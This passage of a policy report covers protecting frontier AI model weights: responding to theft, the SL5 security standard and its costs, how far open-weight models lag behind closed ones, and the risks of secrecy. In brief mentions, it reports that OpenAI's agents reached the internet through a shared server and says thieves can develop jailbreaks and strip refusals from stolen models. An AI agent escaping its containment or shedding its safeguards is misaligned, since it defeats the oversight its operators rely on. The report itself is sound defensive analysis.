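If a theft would do $10 billion of harm and an interruption would cost $5 million, the team should cut the connection even if the chance of a real theft is only 1 in 2,000. Investigators sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who it is, but that isn't worth the risk while the intruder may be stealing the weights. The company also needs to authorize the people on duty in advance to cut the connection without an executive's approval.

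To confirm what was stolen, investigators compare the size and timing of the transfer with the files the server could read. If the stolen file was encrypted, they need to find out whether the key was taken too. Changing the key protects only future copies of the file, since the old key still opens the stolen one. The team therefore has to check every use of the old key and destroy any copies of it not needed for the investigation. If investigators can't tell from the logs whether the thief has a usable model, the company should assume that the thief does.

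To cut off an intruder's access, the team should cancel all the credentials the intruder may have used at the same time, because cancelling them one by one would alert the intruder. It should disconnect the affected machines but leave them running, since switching them off erases their memory, which may contain the intruder's tools. An intruder who could read the weights may also have been able to change them, so the team has to check the signature of every model still in service.

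To preserve evidence, investigators copy memory, disks and logs to storage that the company's usual administrators can't alter, and record who handles each copy. They should not discuss the case on the company's ordinary chat system, because an intruder who can read their plans can stay ahead of them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages.

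A company that finds an intruder should notify those who can help sooner than the law requires. A cloud provider may be able to find the other end of the intruder's connection within hours, and another developer may have the same intruder on its network. The company should tell them, the police and the relevant security agencies while the facts are still uncertain, and correct its account later. It can usually wait to tell the public until the intruder is out, but it should not wait until it knows everything, because possible victims need time to prepare.

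Nobody can recall the stolen copy. If the thief demands a ransom, paying it gets the company only a promise to delete the file, which the company cannot verify. If the thief publishes the weights, the company can ask websites to remove them. Removal won't stop a determined person from getting a copy, but it may keep the model away from casual users. A watermark in the weights could help the company identify which server they came from.

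The developer still has the same model as the thief, which is an important advantage. It can remove the refusals from a copy in a sealed environment to find out what the thief can now do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use it to look for flaws in widely used programs and help their makers fix them before the thief attacks. If the model could help with biological weapons, the developer can warn health agencies and the companies that make DNA to order.

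After a theft, the developer also has to strengthen the protections on its public service, because the thief can study the stolen model in private and develop jailbreaks without risking an account ban. Some of these jailbreaks may work on the public version too. New filters can block them, and closer monitoring may catch the thief testing them.

This work is most useful while the stolen model is better than any model people can freely download. The developer also shouldn't put its next model on the same servers until it knows how the thief got in.

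## What stronger security would cost and what it would gain

If the reported reviews are right, OpenAI and Anthropic are about two levels short of SL5, the level at which a system might withstand attacks by the most capable states. To reach it, a developer would have to spend money and time, and its researchers would lose some freedom. The benefit is harder to judge, because anyone can already download a model that is only a few months behind the best ones on sale.

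### What SL5 would take

The SL5 standard drafted by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of published research and have years to spend, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. The standard covers 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control and supply chains, taken from the US government's general catalogue of security measures, and adds guidance on how to apply them at SL5. This first version covers only what a company has to plan years ahead, mainly buildings, hardware and staff, so that SL5 is possible by 2028 or 2029. The task force behind it wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and does not expect them to adopt everything now.

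At SL5, the company would develop and train its models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The weights would be kept in enclosed areas of this network called weight enclaves. Researchers and AI agents could try new code elsewhere on the network, but only tested and signed code could run inside an enclave. Each enclave would be in a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. The company would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives.

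That last rule might prevent a company from training one model across several sites, because the machines have to keep combining their results. If they do this every ten seconds, they do it 8,640 times a day, while a courier carrying drives might allow only one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a daily exchange might work for some reinforcement learning, but call the idea speculative. They have not settled whether encrypted long-distance cables could be safe enough to use instead.

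The buildings would follow the rules for rooms where the US government handles its most sensitive intelligence. They would have no windows unless safety codes required them, no wireless devices, and shielding to stop spies from picking up signals computers give off. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest level of vetting, including repair technicians, would need a constant escort.

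The accelerators would have to protect the weights even if an intruder controlled the server around them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so an AI company has to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

### Why RAND thought SL5 impossible in 2024

RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A company that disconnects its model from the internet can't sell access to it. RAND therefore wanted specialised hardware that would hold the weights and still let the model serve customers, but nobody had built it. Several other measures on the SL5 list also needed development, even though RAND had left out anything that required new research or might not be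 feasible.

Thiergart and colleagues partly avoid this problem by designing for a company that is close to automating AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it, so it could afford to keep the model offline. This is plausible, but the company would still have to give up, or at least postpone, the income from its best model.

The bigger difficulty is that SL5 may not be ready before AI can automate research. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top research teams as soon as early 2027, at least a year before the standard's target date. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also says that automated AI research will likely arrive before SL5 if nothing changes. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives an even longer estimate, saying SL5 could take five years of research and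 development.

### What governments could do

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons why companies will not spend enough on security on their own. First, they bear only part of the harm from a security failure. For example, if a foreign state hides a back door in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't.

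Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, wants the US government to develop the security capabilities that companies lack, without necessarily requiring companies to use them yet. The National Security Agency (NSA) would help companies audit their code, and the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers can't use. The government would also build a small, highly secure data centre that could run models but not train them from scratch. If a developer discovered after training that a model was unexpectedly dangerous, it could move the model there.

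Full-scale secure data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does its national laboratories. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* also want public money for security that companies can't justify commercially. Several employees of Irregular, which sells security testing and could profit from the recommendations, co-wrote the paper. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias.

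### What is known about the cost

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much SL5 would slow research. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or impossible. They disagreed just as sharply about capping the output of systems that hold weights. Some called caps very useful and nearly harmless, while others called them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

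Stronger security would slow work down and require more equipment and labor. Under RAND's measures, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, so breakdowns would last longer. All answers would have to take the same time so that a spy could learn nothing from the delays, and quick answers would therefore be held back. An isolated network also needs its own copies of the software libraries and tools that engineers normally get online, and someone has to screen every update. Thiergart and colleagues also want two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, in case one has a flaw.

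The best evidence may come from Anthropic, which has built a trial version of such a workplace. In May 2026, the company postponed the project from mid-May to the end of September so that the same people could work on more general security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and was running real workloads in them to test how much the security reduced productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

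Anthropic has become more willing to use isolation, but it has not announced that its research will move to an isolated network. Running a finished model in isolation is much easier than having hundreds of people develop the next one on an isolated network. The prototype did not include matching physical security, and Anthropic's October update gives no figure for the productivity lost, so it is still unclear whether the company's doubts in May were mistaken.

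A company that cares only about its lead over competitors could compare

slowdown × months spent working this way

with

chance of theft × months of lead lost.

If there is a 30% chance of a theft this year and it would erase a company's three-month lead, the expected loss is 0.9 months. Security measures that slowed the company's work by 7.5% over the year would set it back by the same amount, so the company would reject any that slowed it more. The public has more at stake than the company's lead, because a thief could use the model to hurt people. Nevo argues for government help for this reason.

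Companies could reduce the burden by protecting their most dangerous models first. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes at least SL4-type protection for internal models, such as those without safeguards, that pose more risk than the company's best public model. Fewer people use these models, and the company would learn which rules its staff find unworkable before extending them. The commentary also recommends surveying employees about the rules, since a security plan that drives away good researchers may never be approved.

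### How far behind open-weight models are

Protecting a model's weights gains little if a thief can soon download an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. The research group Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index of general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch, estimates the lag for hacking alone, as does *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK institute AISI.

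| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | The best at the time | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | The best at the time | 4–7 months |

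The lag depends on the test. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on another general index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). *How far behind are open models?*, an older analysis, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. The private results may be more accurate because developers can prepare for public tests more easily.

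Still, three months is a reasonable estimate for general ability, and it supports a simple argument against expensive security. If criminals stole the best public model today and published it, an unguarded model of that quality would be available about three months early. Preventing that doesn't seem worth spending billions and slowing down research.

### Why a few months may still matter

Raschka's figures cover only publicly available models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and open-weight models catch up three months after the release, a thief who steals the model on the first day of internal use has it seven months before open-weight models catch up. This is a good reason to protect unreleased models more strongly and to worry less about a model that has been on sale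 for months.

The same lag also means more when progress is faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI abilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. A three-month lag therefore used to mean a difference of

2^(3/8) ≈ 1.3 times,

and now means at least

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7 times.

If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, a three-month lag would mean an eightfold difference (2³ = 8). The lag may not stay at three months, but this calculation shows why a company close to automating its research has more to protect than the current lag suggests.

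A model can also be close to the best in general and far behind in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the best models in general ability when its weights were released in July. That month, British and American government testers published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A thief who wanted to hack would then have gained much more from a stolen American model than from Kimi K3.

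Kimi K3.1 Pro has since removed much of that difference. AISI found that it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated company networks. Anthropic had introduced Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released Kimi's weights in November, so Anthropic's restrictions and security kept this level of hacking ability from the general public for about five months. The delay was useful, given that Anthropic's partners found 10,000 critical flaws in a single month. But defenders who have not yet fixed their systems have lost that protection. Each successful attack with Kimi cost only about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

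### A safeguard that travels with the weights

A company that releases a model's weights can't attach filters or account checks to them, but it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and that omission carries over to every downloaded copy. This is hard to do thoroughly for hacking, because hacking draws on general programming skill, which a model sold to programmers needs. It might work better in biology, where a weapon-maker needs more specialised facts.

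A model's weights also include its trained refusals, at least until someone removes them. But Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, so the testers did not need a jailbreak.

### What the lag does not affect

Stronger security has benefits that do not depend on how good open-weight models are. It makes it harder to tamper with a model that hospitals or armies rely on. An air-gapped network also helps contain AI agents. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July through a shared software server, and a truly isolated network would not have had that route. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet added measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, but they expect their defences against states to provide much of the same protection.

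But guarding the weights does little to protect training methods, which RAND considers far harder to contain. A state with plenty of chips might steal the methods and train its own model. Distillation may also narrow the gap without anyone stealing weights.

The lag could change. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Releasing the weights spreads the model further by letting other companies run it on their own machines. If Moonshot and its competitors decided that they would earn more by keeping their models closed, the lag would grow and a stolen copy would be more valuable.

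A company would have to start switching to SL5 while it was still training a model, based on a forecast of the model's danger that could be wrong. A six-month switch would take twice as long as the best open-weight model's current lag, so a company that waited until the model was on sale might finish after everyone else had the same abilities.

### Outside research and staff freedom

Strict security makes it harder for outsiders to study a model. An independent researcher in a weight enclave would need an escort and could run only code that the company had already tested and signed. To add a new test partway through, she would need permission from the company she was evaluating. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access than usual, and is due to propose by 15 December how governments could support this. Embedding helps a few selected people, but not the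 many academics who now learn about AI by examining the internals of open-weight models.

AISI counts safety research among the benefits of open weights, along with private hosting and adapting models to particular tasks. Krywko reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned of "full AI communism" if open models came to dominate. OpenAI sells closed models, so it would benefit if governments agreed with him. A sensible policy would depend on what a model can do. Openness has large benefits and few dangers for most models, but that may not be true of one that can help a beginner make a biological weapon.

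Employees would lose some freedom too. On top of the strict vetting, those at the highest levels would face close monitoring and limits on the jobs they could take after leaving. If companies relied on government clearances, which in the United States normally go only to citizens, they might have to keep many foreign researchers away from their most important work.

### Secrecy and power

Secrecy can also give a few people too much power. Suppose a company has an isolated model that does the work of thousands of researchers, and only a few dozen people know what it can do. The company's executives could use the model to gain an advantage over competitors, regulators or political opponents, and outsiders might never find out. An employee who wanted to warn the public would struggle to take evidence out of the building, and the false details planted to identify spies would also identify whistleblowers.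 Government-owned data centres would not solve this problem, because officials would then have physical control of the model.

Theft could easily be worse, though. Courts, legislators or a new board can force a secretive company to open up, but a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would not answer to them, and nobody could recall the copy. Theft also would not necessarily spread power more widely, because a state that kept its copy secret would become a second secret owner. If a thief published the weights, many more people would have them, including those the safeguards were meant to stop.

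For the most dangerous models, the case for protecting the weights therefore seems stronger than the case against. It doesn't justify secrecy about everything else, because a company can protect the weights and still publish what the model can do, which rules it follows and who may use it without restrictions. Some controls on weights also limit the people in charge. A chief executive who needs a second person's approval can't secretly take a copy, as long as that person can safely refuse.

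Companies face a harder decision about information that would help both the public and a thief. Spies can learn what to steal when a company announces a breakthrough in automated research, and how to steal it when the company describes its weak points. Anthropic leaves some details out of its public safety roadmap for this reason, but gives the full version to its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust and every full-time employee. Sharing it this widely makes it harder for managers to hide poor security from staff, but also gives spies many more people to recruit.
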